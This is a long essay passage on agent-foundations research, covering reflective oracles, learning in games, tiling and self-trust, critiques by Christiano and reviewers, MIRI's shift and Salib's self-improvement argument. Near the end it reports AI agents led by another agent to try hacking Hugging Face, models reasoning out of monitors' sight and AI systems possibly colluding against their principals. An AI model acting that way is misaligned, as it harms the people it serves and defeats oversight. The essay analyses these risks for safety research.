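Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists by using a fixed-point theorem, much as Christiano and his co-authors did for their self-referential credence function. The argument goes as follows:

1. Make two lists. One gives the probability that the oracle returns 1 for each query, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1. The lists can start out wrong.
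2. Revise the oracle's probabilities to fit the programs' probabilities. If the second list gives M a probability above p, the oracle must return 1 for the query (M, p). If it gives M a probability below p, the oracle must return 0. If it gives M exactly p, any probability is allowed.
3. Revise the programs' probabilities by looking one step ahead. If M's next step is a coin toss, average the old probabilities of the two states it could lead to. If its next step is a query, do the same, but weight the average by the oracle's old probabilities. If M halts, use its output.
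4. There is always at least one allowed revision, and any mixture of allowed revisions is also allowed. The freedom at exactly p also ensures that a limit of allowed revisions is allowed. By an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, some pair of lists is then an allowed revision of itself.
5. Looking one step ahead doesn't change this pair, so looking any number of steps ahead doesn't either. For every program that halts, the second list must therefore be correct. The first list then describes a reflective oracle.

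This proof doesn't show how to find the oracle, but Leike and colleagues give a search procedure that does. At stage k, it tests rough answers to the first k queries, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ, by running the programs for k steps. If the answers pass, it refines them and adds another query. If no refinement passes, it backtracks. The answers converge to those of a reflective oracle.

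An oracle that we can approximate in this way is limit-computable. We can stop the search at any time and read its current answers, but we can't tell how close they are to the final ones.

### Agents that use the same oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle O to build agents that choose the better of two actions. Let u(1) and u(0) be the expected payoffs of actions 1 and 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent queries O(E, 1/2) and takes the action that O returns. E calculates the payoffs by simulating the world, including the other agents in it. The simulation ends because each simulated agent makes a single query instead of running a simulation of its own.

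In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads. Suppose the first player plays heads with probability s and the second with probability r. The first player wins with probability r if it plays heads and 1 − r if it plays tails, so its E outputs 1 with probability (r − (1 − r) + 1)/2 = r, and its query is whether r is above 1/2. By a similar calculation, the second player's query is whether 1 − s is above 1/2.

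If r were above 1/2, the first player would always play heads and the second would then always play tails, so r would be 0. If r were below 1/2, the first player would always play tails and the second would always play heads, so r would be 1. The only consistent value is r = 1/2, and the same reasoning gives s = 1/2. Each agent just takes the better action, and the randomness comes from how the oracle breaks ties.

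Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium whenever the oracle meets its two conditions for their queries. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it.

### A Bayesian among Bayesians

The agents in this result already know how their world works. Leike and colleagues extended the approach to agents that have to learn. Each agent has a list of possible environments, which contains every environment that a program with access to O can generate. Such a program can also compute a weighted average over the whole list and the best policy according to that average. So the list includes worlds that contain other Bayesian agents with the same list.

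Programs that never halt could have prevented this, because their probabilities of outputting 1 and 0 add up to less than 1. The oracle assigns the missing probability to 1 or 0 in a consistent way. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states that each agent has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

However, a grain of truth ensures only that an agent learns to predict what follows from the actions it takes. It may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. Each is nearly certain that departing from its routine would end all future reward, so neither deviates. Their forecasts are accurate and both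 have a grain of truth, but the second agent wins only a third of the rounds, when it could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads.

Agents can avoid this by using Thompson sampling. Such an agent picks a possible world at random according to its current credences, spends a while doing what would be best in that world, and then picks again. Because it sometimes acts on hypotheses it considers unlikely, it keeps testing its beliefs. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent uses Thompson sampling, the probability that an agent's strategy is within any given margin of the best reply, however small, approaches 1 over time.

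"Best" here means the best the agent can do from its current position. An agent that destroyed its dam while experimenting would count as doing its best if nothing it did afterwards could make a difference. So Thompson sampling doesn't protect agents from traps.

### Random play by agents that don't randomize

Leike and colleagues also claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian agents that use a reflective oracle and don't experiment. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) found that this claim lacked a proof, and they supplied one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Their proof covers infinitely repeated games in which the players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. The players don't have to know that the others are Bayesian.

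In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up playing heads or tails at random, each about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian agent never needs to randomize. One of its options is always at least as good as any mixture of them.

Foster and Young's impossibility theorem relies on this fact. They add a small random amount to each payoff, so two actions almost never have exactly the same expected payoff. Rational players will then almost never randomize. But if neither player randomizes, they can't both predict each other correctly and act on their predictions.

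Wyeth and colleagues avoid this conclusion because their theory doesn't allow arbitrary random changes to the payoffs. The oracle's treatment of programs that never halt is also flexible enough to make two actions exactly equally good. This is a valid answer to the theorem, but the equilibrium then depends on the oracle producing exact ties. Players without an oracle would need some other way to stay unpredictable.

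Nachbar's theorem relies on a different assumption, that for every random strategy on the list, the list also has a deterministic one that only makes moves the random strategy would make with at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues' list doesn't satisfy this, because it includes a strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the tth program would do. Every deterministic strategy on the list is the tth program for some t, so in round t it makes a move that this strategy would never make.

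Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest assumption to justify is that all the players use the same oracle. They suggest this assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict themselves

The assumption is more natural for a single agent that predicts both its environment and itself. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It predicts its own later actions instead of planning them, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff given those predictions. Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's actual behaviour is among the possibilities included in its model of itself. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a list of policies for which this is true.

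A self-model can be right about everything the agent does and still lead to bad choices. The earlier agent presses a red button because it is 90% confident that its other press will be red, although it would earn more by pressing green both times. A variant of this agent remembers its first press but expects to press red second whatever it presses first. It presses red both times, which confirms its prediction. It never finds out that it would have pressed green again if it had pressed green first. According to Wyeth and colleagues, existing arguments that Self-AIXI learns to act optimally need a technical condition called "reasonable off-policy", which nobody has shown to hold for any pair of policy and environment lists.

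Meulemans and colleagues combine an agent's model of its environment and its model of itself into one. Their agents consider possible universes, each of which describes the agent's own actions along with everything else. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

Suppose such an agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma above against a copy of itself, and is 90% confident that they will make the same choice. Cooperating is worth 0.9 × $2 = $1.80, and defecting is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $3 = $1.20. The agent therefore follows evidential decision theory and cooperates, as it would at any confidence above 75%. In matching pennies, the same confidence doesn't help the agent choose, because it makes heads and tails look equally good.

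Meulemans and colleagues also show that agents will often have such beliefs if their priors favour simple universes. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the program that describes one agent can also describe the other.

Kosoy left open how reasoners that think alike might cooperate, and expected that work on this would have to start with the grain of truth problem. Meulemans and colleagues have made real progress on that question for idealized agents. But their main theorem guarantees only that each agent ends up doing roughly what is best according to its own beliefs, and a stronger result needs further conditions. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent doesn't take, so two copies that always defect may never find out whether they would both have cooperated if one of them had.

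To give these agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues use either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor. They define the inductor as a weighted average over programs:

> ρ = Σ w(M) · λ(M)

Here λ(M) is the probability distribution over histories that program M produces, and w(M) is M's weight in the prior. Each program can query whether the probability ρ gives to a bit b following a history x is greater than a fraction p. So ρ is an average over universes that may contain agents that use ρ to predict. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent ρ exists.

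The inductor leaves out the missing probability of programs that never halt, whereas a reflective oracle assigns it arbitrarily. The drawback is that all the inductor's agents must share one prior, while agents with a reflective oracle can have different ones. A program must also set a limit on its queries before producing each bit, so the inductor's agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

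These agents could exist only in worlds whose laws include a reflective oracle. No program can compute such an oracle, so no computer can simulate those worlds. Fallenstein and colleagues see such models as a way to separate the effects of limited computing power from the effects of being part of the world. Their results suggest that being part of the world doesn't by itself prevent a learner from having a correct model of it. Whether a learner with limited time can have one remains an open question.

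### Learning without a correct model

A learner with limited time may not need a correct model to play well. It can try to keep its regret low, where regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the single best action. One way is to give each action a weight, increase the weights of actions that would have paid well, and choose at random in proportion to the weights. With two actions and payoffs between $0 and $1, a suitable version of this method has an average regret of at most √(ln 2 / (2T)) after T rounds, which is about 0.6 cents a round after 10,000 rounds.

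This bound holds for any opponent, so the learner doesn't need a grain of truth. The opponent can know the weights, as long as it can't see the learner's random choice in advance. An opponent that could see the choice would win every round of matching pennies. Either always playing heads or always playing tails would have won at least half of those rounds, so the learner's average regret would be at least 50 cents. A no-regret learner therefore relies on randomness, just as a reflective oracle does.

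More demanding methods also eliminate a player's regret for not making a consistent swap, such as playing tails whenever it played heads. If all players use such methods, their record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a referee picks a past round at random and tells each player only their own move. The record is a correlated equilibrium if no player could then gain by making a different move. Any average gain from switching to tails on hearing "heads" would equal the player's average regret for not having made that swap throughout, so it vanishes as the regret does.

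In matching pennies, the first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. HT denotes a round in which the first player plays heads and the second plays tails. If the first player can't gain by switching after hearing "heads", HH must be at least as common as HT. If the second player can't gain by switching after hearing "tails", HT must be at least as common as TT. The remaining two conditions require TT to be at least as common as TH, and TH at least as common as HH. All four must therefore be equally common, as they would be if both players tossed fair coins.

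But the rounds can still be predictable with these frequencies. The players could repeat HH, HT, TT, TH forever without either having any regret, because no fixed swap would have helped. A player who noticed the pattern could win every round, and a Bayesian with a grain of truth would notice it.

Regret also leaves out how the other player would have reacted to different moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting earns $1 more in each round whatever the other player does. Every round of cooperation therefore adds a dollar of regret, so no-regret learners end up defecting almost all the time and earn about $1 a round. Leike and colleagues' Bayesian players can earn $2 a round forever, because they expect the other player to respond to a defection.

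Finally, a learner with a low average regret can still make bad individual decisions. An average regret of 0.6 cents over 10,000 rounds adds up to about $59, and the learner could have lost all of it in 59 rounds, at about $1 each. Fallenstein and colleagues' theorem applies to a game that the agents play only once, but it requires an oracle.

### Logical inductors as opponents

A logical inductor does better than a no-regret learner at finding patterns, and it doesn't need a complete description of its opponent. Each trader can bet on one pattern and ignore everything else. Suppose two players use logical inductors to play matching pennies once a day, and each inductor receives the previous day's moves as new facts. If the players fell into the cycle of HH, HT, TT, TH, a trader could profit by predicting it. The prices would then reflect the cycle, and players who acted on those prices would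 break it.

Suppose each player makes the best reply to its inductor's price for "the other player will play heads today". If the first player's price stayed above 50 cents, it would play heads every day. The second player's inductor would learn this, and the second player would play tails every day. The first player's price would then fall towards zero, contradicting the assumption that it stayed above 50 cents. A price that stayed below 50 cents would lead to a similar contradiction. So if the prices settle, they must settle at 50 cents, and the players' moves will then depend on fluctuations that no fast trader can predict.

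However, the definition of a logical inductor doesn't guarantee that the prices will settle. It makes the price of any one sentence converge, but here the inductors price a new sentence every day. Still, the argument suggests that learners with similar computing power can predict each other fairly well even if neither can simulate the other. A full theorem would also have to cover games in which a player's move affects what the others do later, where the inductors would need sensible beliefs about moves they don't make.

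### When more than one forecast would come true

In matching pennies, only one pair of probabilities is consistent. Often there are several. Let M be a program that outputs whatever the oracle returns:

> M = O(M, 1/2)

If the oracle always returns 1, M always outputs 1, which makes the answer correct. The oracle is also correct if it always returns 0, or if it tosses a fair coin. The two conditions don't determine which of these it does.

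The same thing happens when two drivers meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Either convention is a Nash equilibrium, and so is each driver choosing a side by tossing a fair coin, in which case they crash half the time. A reflective oracle could produce any of the three. If the drivers use different oracles, one may expect both to keep left while the other expects both to keep right. They will then crash, although each driver's prediction would have been correct if the other had used the same oracle.

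Learning doesn't always lead to the better outcome. No-regret learners may settle on either convention, depending on the early rounds. For Bayesian players, the outcome can depend on their priors. A logical inductor has the same problem with a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor prices it above 50 cents, because a price near $1 and a price near zero would both be accurate.

Forecasts that people act on can work in the same way. Suppose a bank's customers trust a forecaster and will withdraw their savings if it predicts that the bank will probably fail. The bank will fail if they withdraw their savings and survive otherwise. Either forecast would be correct, so we can't tell from the forecaster's track record whether it will give the one that is better for the customers.

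## Do the remaining problems justify dedicated research?

The theorems so far describe reasoners that nobody can build, or that would take far too long to give useful answers. Researchers who know this work well disagree about whether anyone should look for more such theorems. The main argument against doing so is that an AI system able to design its own successor will also be able to judge it.

### One more quantity to estimate

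Christiano makes the following argument in his Arbital essay on stable self-improvement. Suppose an agent A shares our values and can estimate any empirical or mathematical quantity as well as we can. Let U measure how good an outcome is by those values. A is considering an outcome in which another agent B exists, where B could be a new design or A itself after it has seen more of the world. The expected value of U given that B exists is another such quantity, so by assumption A estimates it as well as we would, without predictably overestimating or underestimating it. A therefore gives B's existence the right weight when it decides what to do.

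At the reservoir, such an agent would estimate how often to expect floods with its successor in charge and how often without, rather than ask whether it can prove that every setting the successor picks will be safe. If it expected one flood in a thousand years with the successor and one in a hundred without, it would hand over control of the gates.

Christiano concludes that developers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they don't, they can probably leave it safely to that AI. He would rather work on other parts of AI safety.

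This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an agent needs proofs before it can build a successor. But A only has to estimate as well as we do, and people have little practice at estimating the value of agents smarter than themselves. If we are bad at it, A may be just as bad. A also has to share our values, because an agent that shares them only roughly may approve a successor that shares them less.

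Christiano's conclusion is also about whether the agent will choose well, which is a separate question from whether we can predict its choices. An agent that expects to face counterfactual mugging can have perfectly accurate beliefs and still have good reason to rewrite its own decision rule, and its designers would want to know beforehand what it would become.

### Tens of changes or billions

A long series of ever more powerful systems leaves little room for error in each one, which is one reason to want more than good estimates. To keep the total risk from ten successors below 1%, each had to get through about 3,000 storms without a failure. With a billion independent changes, each would need about 300 billion trials without a failure to meet the same limit.

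A great deal therefore depends on whether Christiano is right to expect only tens of major changes. If he is, ordinary engineering evidence may be enough. A learning system that adjusts itself with every new piece of data makes far more than ten changes. But ordinary software updates also consist of many small changes, and they fail much less often than they would if each one added a separate risk.

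Christiano considers two problems that could arise when an AI system decides whether to make risky changes. The system might be reckless, but one with our values and well-calibrated beliefs would balance reliability and efficiency correctly. Or it might correctly decide that it shouldn't make any risky changes, while less careful competitors get ahead. Research done now could then save the careful developers time. Christiano replies that a human-level AI would be as good as people are at engineering reliable systems, so it could do this research when needed. He guesses that starting early wouldn't help much.

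That guess depends on how much time the careful developers will have. They could have time to let their AI system work on the problem from scratch if their lead is several years, but they would be very glad to have the answer already if it is only a few weeks.

Christiano's plan to have each system check the next one works best when a change brings only a small benefit, because the old system can then evaluate the new one's arguments and finished work. But the people who started the series can closely follow only the first few steps. After ten improvements, they depend on ten successive checks, most of them done by systems they can't evaluate.

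Safe and dangerous designs may also lie close together, so that a small programming mistake could turn a safe design into a dangerous one. Christiano answers that we can choose a design that is far from any deceptive one, with only broken or obviously malicious systems in between. But someone has to find out which designs have this property, and that seems to require dedicated research.

### Can an AI system learn how to reason?

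Leaving the problem to an AI system won't work if the system can't recognize a good answer. Its designers decide, at least implicitly, what it accepts as valid reasoning. If they leave out a pattern of reasoning that people accept, the system will treat that pattern as a mistake and design successors that reject it too. The result could be a powerful reasoner that never learns to reason properly about itself.

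Christiano is sceptical, because a system whose goal is accurate prediction will tend to accept whatever patterns of reasoning produce it. The system can come to rely on the laws of arithmetic as it does on the laws of nature. He thinks people did something similar, since the history of mathematics includes long arguments about which rules of logic to accept. Even if our brains have some rules built in, those rules came from natural selection, which doesn't reason.

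This is the learning-theoretic reduction again, and it is convincing for reasoning that leads to predictions someone can check. But some standards of reasoning make no difference to an agent's predictions. For example, an agent that pays Omega in counterfactual mugging and one that refuses can predict equally well. Both think the coin is fair before the flip, and both know it landed heads once they have seen it, so neither learns from its predictions that it should change. An agent's predictions also don't show whether it has a good rule for deciding when to hand over control permanently, which it may use only once. Designers can probably leave an agent's standards of belief to learning, but it looks harder to do the same for its standards of choice.

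Christiano allows that reasoning about oneself might be a productive test case for theories of logical uncertainty, but he doesn't think this was MIRI's motivation. He also expects methods for approving successors to be of little use unless they improve an agent's predictions.

### Twelve reviewers and three papers

In 2016, while deciding how much money to give MIRI, the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy asked four of its technical advisers and eight outside experts to assess some of MIRI's recent work. It published their anonymous reviews as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

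One of the papers implements a form of self-trust in HOL, a system for writing and checking proofs, and applies it to an idea related to parametric polymorphism. The other two are about logical uncertainty and give methods for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. One method respects the logical relations between the claims, and the other respects observed patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π.

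One adviser doubted that the problem in the first paper would ever matter, because the adviser expected AI agents to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic when it is useful but don't work mainly by proving theorems. In his reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), Nate Soares of MIRI points out that diagonalization isn't specific to logic. Diagonalization means constructing a case that does the opposite of whatever a reasoner concludes about it. Soares adds that if a heuristic approximates a method that wouldn't work, the heuristic probably won't work well either.

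Soares is right about diagonalization, because a program that runs a forecaster on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts defeats heuristic forecasters as easily as logical ones. His point about approximation is weaker, because it assumes that the heuristics approximate something like proof search. They might instead approximate well-calibrated prediction. MIRI's paper on logical induction, which Soares mentions as forthcoming, shows that an idealized predictor of this kind learns to trust its later beliefs.

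Another adviser agreed with Christiano and thought the problem probably wouldn't affect probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability by the same kinds of evidence people use. Soares agreed with most of this. He also accepted that, by default, nobody will have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it is to make such systems safe without that understanding, and how much basic research can change which kind of AI comes first.

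Ten years later, there is little sign that basic research has changed which kind of AI comes first. Levine writes that even the engineers who design current systems often can't understand how they think, except by reading the text the systems produce while reasoning. According to an abstract of the 2016 grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed that MIRI's work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. But this doesn't settle how hard it is to make poorly understood systems safe, and if Soares was right about that, we are now in the situation he wanted to avoid.

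A reviewer also asked why MIRI didn't settle for a finite chain of theories, each able to trust the next. Soares replied that a long enough chain would do for agents that reason in arithmetic, but nobody at MIRI was planning to run such agents. He saw the Löbian obstacle as a symptom of a gap in our understanding of abstract reasoning. Such symptoms are often easy to work around, but MIRI wanted to use this one to find out what was missing.

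### The long run and the next decision

One reviewer had a different objection, that the papers dealt with the long run when what matters is whether a particular system behaves reasonably now. The reviewer preferred research like the work on double Q-learning. Q-learning is a popular way for an agent to learn the value of its options by trial and reward, and it tends to overestimate those values.

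Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three-quarters of the time, so the larger estimate averages 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5 instead of 0. Double Q-learning avoids the error in this example by keeping two sets of estimates and using one to pick an action and the other to value it. The reviewer noted that it also improved the performance of practical systems.

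An agent that uses Q-learning thus trusts its own choices too much, and researchers found a remedy without a general theory of self-trust. Soares agreed that such research is worth doing, but he expected machine learning researchers to do it anyway. He thought MIRI would add more by working on problems they were likely to neglect. This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't answer the objection, which applies equally to many later results on self-trust and tiling.

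Some reviewers were harsher. One wrote that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities", though this reviewer admitted not reading the papers carefully and liked the general area. Another found gaps in a central proof, and MIRI responded with clarifications. Soares didn't find either paper on logical uncertainty particularly compelling. It interested him that the simplest methods for respecting logic seemed incompatible with the simplest methods for respecting patterns. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, so the reviewers were judging two parts of a result they hadn't seen. MIRI had also submitted its paper on the grain of truth problem, but Open Philanthropy left it out of the review.

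Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite what it called strong reservations about the research. The next year, it gave $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* explains that the first grant was small because Open Philanthropy wasn't convinced that MIRI's approach was better than other approaches to AI safety. Open Philanthropy had also found the technical quality of the work hard to judge.

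### Trust in three directions

Demski defends the research without relying on proof-based agents. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He now prefers probabilistic results, which he thinks can be strong enough with solutions that look less suspicious. He would also rather prove that a system is safe overall than have the system prove that each of its actions is safe. He has therefore given up much of what the reviewers objected to, but still thinks trust is the right subject.

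He gives three practical reasons for studying it, each involving a different pair of decision-makers:

- **An AI system and its successor.** Tiling theorems could show when a system will want to keep its safety-relevant properties as it modifies itself.
- **People and an AI system.** They could also show when we are justified in trusting a system.
- **An AI system and people.** An AI system that trusts people's decisions has no reason to interfere with them. This is a model of corrigibility, which roughly means that a system lets people correct it.

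Demski also uses tiling to test theories of rational choice, since it rules out most of the existing ones.

According to MATS, Demski's premise is that a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. A developer can list the argument's assumptions and show how the conclusion follows from them, but can't prove absolute safety without any assumptions. Demski thinks we don't yet know how to make such an argument when it involves one agent trusting another. He starts with self-trust because it is simpler, though it is already hard.

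The idea that an AI system might trust people is the most surprising of the three. A system that knows more than its operators has no obvious reason to expect to do as well by letting them choose, unless they know something about their own values that it doesn't. But existing models of AI systems that learn people's values assume people know what those values are. Demski hopes to develop a theory of how a system could cooperate with people who are still working out what they want, but he hasn't yet produced one. He suspects that such a system would solve corrigibility.

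That is only one of several gaps. A realistic theory would also have to cover AI systems that serve many people with conflicting values, and cases where people and AI systems use different concepts to describe the world. Demski admits that tiling results are far from offering concrete advice, or at least advice that isn't obvious. He thinks this is partly why so few people work on them. People who expect advanced AI soon have little use for a theory that may not be ready in time.

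One reader suggested that researchers could avoid the theory of unlimited self-improvement by assuming that a system's learning algorithm stays fixed, even if what it learns becomes very powerful. Demski replied that we don't know how to rule out that a learned system contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. He added that studying what the system would eventually converge to doesn't help, because any interesting system takes too long to converge. This is a strong reply, but it also counts against his own tools, because the guarantees for logical inductors are also about what they converge to.

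### MIRI changes direction

MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says that MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, the theoretical programme to which most of this work belongs, for only a few years from 2013. In 2017–2020, its main focus was a new and more engineering-heavy set of research directions.

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that MIRI would keep its research private by default. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) says that the traditional programmes continued alongside the new ones, but outsiders can't easily assess the work from this period. For example, MIRI told donors in 2018 that the recent public results it listed were relatively small compared with a forthcoming paper by Soares on tiling agents.

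In 2024, MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority. MIRI explained in its newsletter that it had become increasingly pessimistic that humanity would solve the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt development of the most advanced AI. Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) reports that MIRI eliminated its agent foundations team as part of this change. A lack of money doesn't seem to have been the reason, since MIRI (2024) said at the end of the year that it had enough reserves for just over two years.

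MIRI stopped this work because it thought time was short, not because it thought the theorems were wrong or the questions confused. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion calls the team "a slam dunk at the time" and says many of its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency in AI. But a shortage of time is a reason against slow theoretical work anywhere, and MIRI had more reason than most to believe in this work.

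The mathematics has improved since the reviews, which came before both logical induction and the tiling theorem for UDT, but it has not yet produced a method that developers use.

In comments that Soares reprints, written before the reviews, Yudkowsky suggested a different standard. He thought the main benefit of such research was to state problems clearly enough for people to see that they are unsolved. He also expected any technique that real systems could use to have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, and regarded complicated proofs as a sign of confusion. By that standard, the best result so far may be that a reasoner should leave a small margin of error in what it believes about its own beliefs. This idea avoids the contradictions in several theories and takes only a few sentences to explain.

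### Who still works on this?

In late 2024, Demski wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. He had no funding for the project he was advertising, which asked participants for ten hours a week.

The group has grown a little since then. Four students, Hanna Gabor, Norman Hsia, Roman Malov and Paul Rapoport, worked with Demski in spring 2025, and Hsia and Rapoport became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*. *Understanding Trust Project Update* reports that weekly meetings have continued and that Demski has funding for 2025 and 2026. At the time of the update, he was seeking more for 2027 and planned to mentor researchers through MATS in summer 2026.

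Others work on related questions, such as reflective oracles, deference to experts, and programs that read each other's code. In a survey published in September 2026, Levine tries to recruit mathematicians for AI safety in general. He offers open problems that require no experience in the field, including how long Löbian proofs have to be. Levine is mainly interested in this logic because it could help AI systems cooperate, but he warns that it could also help them collude against the people they work for.

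So few people work on these problems that another capable researcher could make a noticeable difference, and the cost would be small compared with most research programmes. But the field may be small because most people who considered it were right to work on something else.

### When AI systems write the proofs

Proving theorems is also getting easier. Demski isn't confident that using AI systems in his project with Anson Berns was faster than doing the research by hand. But he felt that one recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, had passed a tipping point where he could just keep making progress.

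The difficulty is working out what has been proved. Demski has been rewriting the results himself to make sure he understands them, and expected even a rough draft to take at least a couple more weeks. Proof-checking software guarantees that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe anything real, and it is easy to make a theorem provable by adding more of them. For example, the software would accept the tiling result that Demski and colleagues got by simply assuming that the agent thinks its own decisions are good.

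The mathematician Terence Tao has described a similar pattern in his own research. He estimates that the papers he writes now would take five times as long without AI, largely because they contain more code, pictures and literature searches than before. He still does the hardest part of a problem with pen and paper.

MATS tells applicants that their suitability for Demski's research is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill, and warns that someone with little mathematics would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs. AI systems can now help a great deal with producing proofs, but this subject needs that help less than it needs help deciding which assumptions are reasonable, which still takes people's time.

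As AI makes proofs easier to produce, the field may also become harder for outsiders to judge. Demski points out that an impressive mathematical model used to be some evidence that its author had thought carefully, and that this evidence is now weaker. Open Philanthropy already had trouble evaluating MIRI's work when people wrote all the proofs.

All this gives some support to Christiano's view that AI systems can do the research when we need it. So far, though, they have needed supervision from someone who already knew what a useful theorem would look like. If nobody keeps working on the subject, there may be nobody who can supervise them when we need the research.

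### Would an AI system build a successor it couldn't trust?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI system able to improve itself would usually have good reason not to, although most accounts of self-improving AI assume that it would do so. People worry that smarter AI systems might have different goals and compete with us for resources. A system considering building a smarter successor has the same reason to worry.

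Suppose a system's goal is to make paper clips, and its training rewarded it only for clips that it made itself. If it copies this goal into its successor, the successor's goal will be to make all the clips itself, which gives it a reason to get rid of its creator. The system might avoid this by having both versions pursue a single shared score. But it may not value the score it was trained on, because training can instead teach a system to value something that usually accompanies reward.

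Salib describes an AI system that learned to open chests in a virtual world, using one key for each chest. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Researchers then put the system in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It kept collecting all the keys, although half were now useless.

A system like this can't easily pass on its real goals, because they are spread across billions of numbers that it may not be able to interpret. Changing its own code doesn't solve this problem. In an online reply, Salib adds that if the changed version had different goals, it would want to keep them and wouldn't change back.

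A system's behavior then depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognize the danger, improve itself, and make its successors share its goals. Salib thinks the abilities will come in that order, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. A system would therefore recognize the danger before it could align its successors, and would wait to improve itself. Salib predicts that progress will level off at about human level, at least if AI systems can influence it.

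He also has an answer for the more dangerous orders. If AI systems solved alignment before they could improve themselves, they would have no reason to wait. But this would be likely only if alignment were easier than making AI more capable. People can already make AI more capable, so in that case we should be able to solve alignment ourselves.

The weak point is the assumption that an AI system that recognizes a danger will refuse to accept it. As Salib acknowledges, people who understand the risks of advanced AI are building it anyway. He blames this partly on competition, and thinks AI systems could cooperate better than people because there may be few of them and they may be able to read each other's code. But even a single system with no competitors might decide to take the risk. Christiano's agent would compare the expected results of building a successor and not building one. If it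 expected people to replace it soon with a system that shared none of its goals, it might prefer to build a successor that shared some of them.

Salib's argument also suggests a downside to research on trust between AI systems. If a lack of trust would stop a system with bad goals from improving itself, a theory that supplied the trust would remove that obstacle. A method for preserving goals works equally well for good and bad goals. Demski's first reason for studying tiling therefore depends on the system having the right properties before it starts to preserve them.

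### AI systems that help to build AI

Salib's argument applies only when the AI system makes the decision. He excludes tools that people use to improve AI, and he warns that people could build superhuman AI directly. When developers tell one system to help build the next, they need to know whether to trust the result. As AI systems do more of this work, people will check a smaller share of it themselves and rely more on one system's judgment of another, so it will become more important to know when such judgments deserve trust.

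It also makes testing and monitoring more urgent. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Another AI agent had given them this goal. Investigators worked out what had happened by reading the agents' written reasoning, without needing a theory of trust. But Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, so such evidence may become harder to get.

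Tests and monitoring are the best evidence available to a developer who has to decide this year whether to let one system train another. A theorem about the distant future of an idealized reasoner adds almost nothing. Theory has more to offer where testing can't settle the matter, such as when nobody can check the answer to a question or reverse a handover. Paying a few people to work on those cases seems easy to justify, since so few do and the cost is low. A plan for the systems now under development would be much harder to justify if it depended on these researchers finishing in time.
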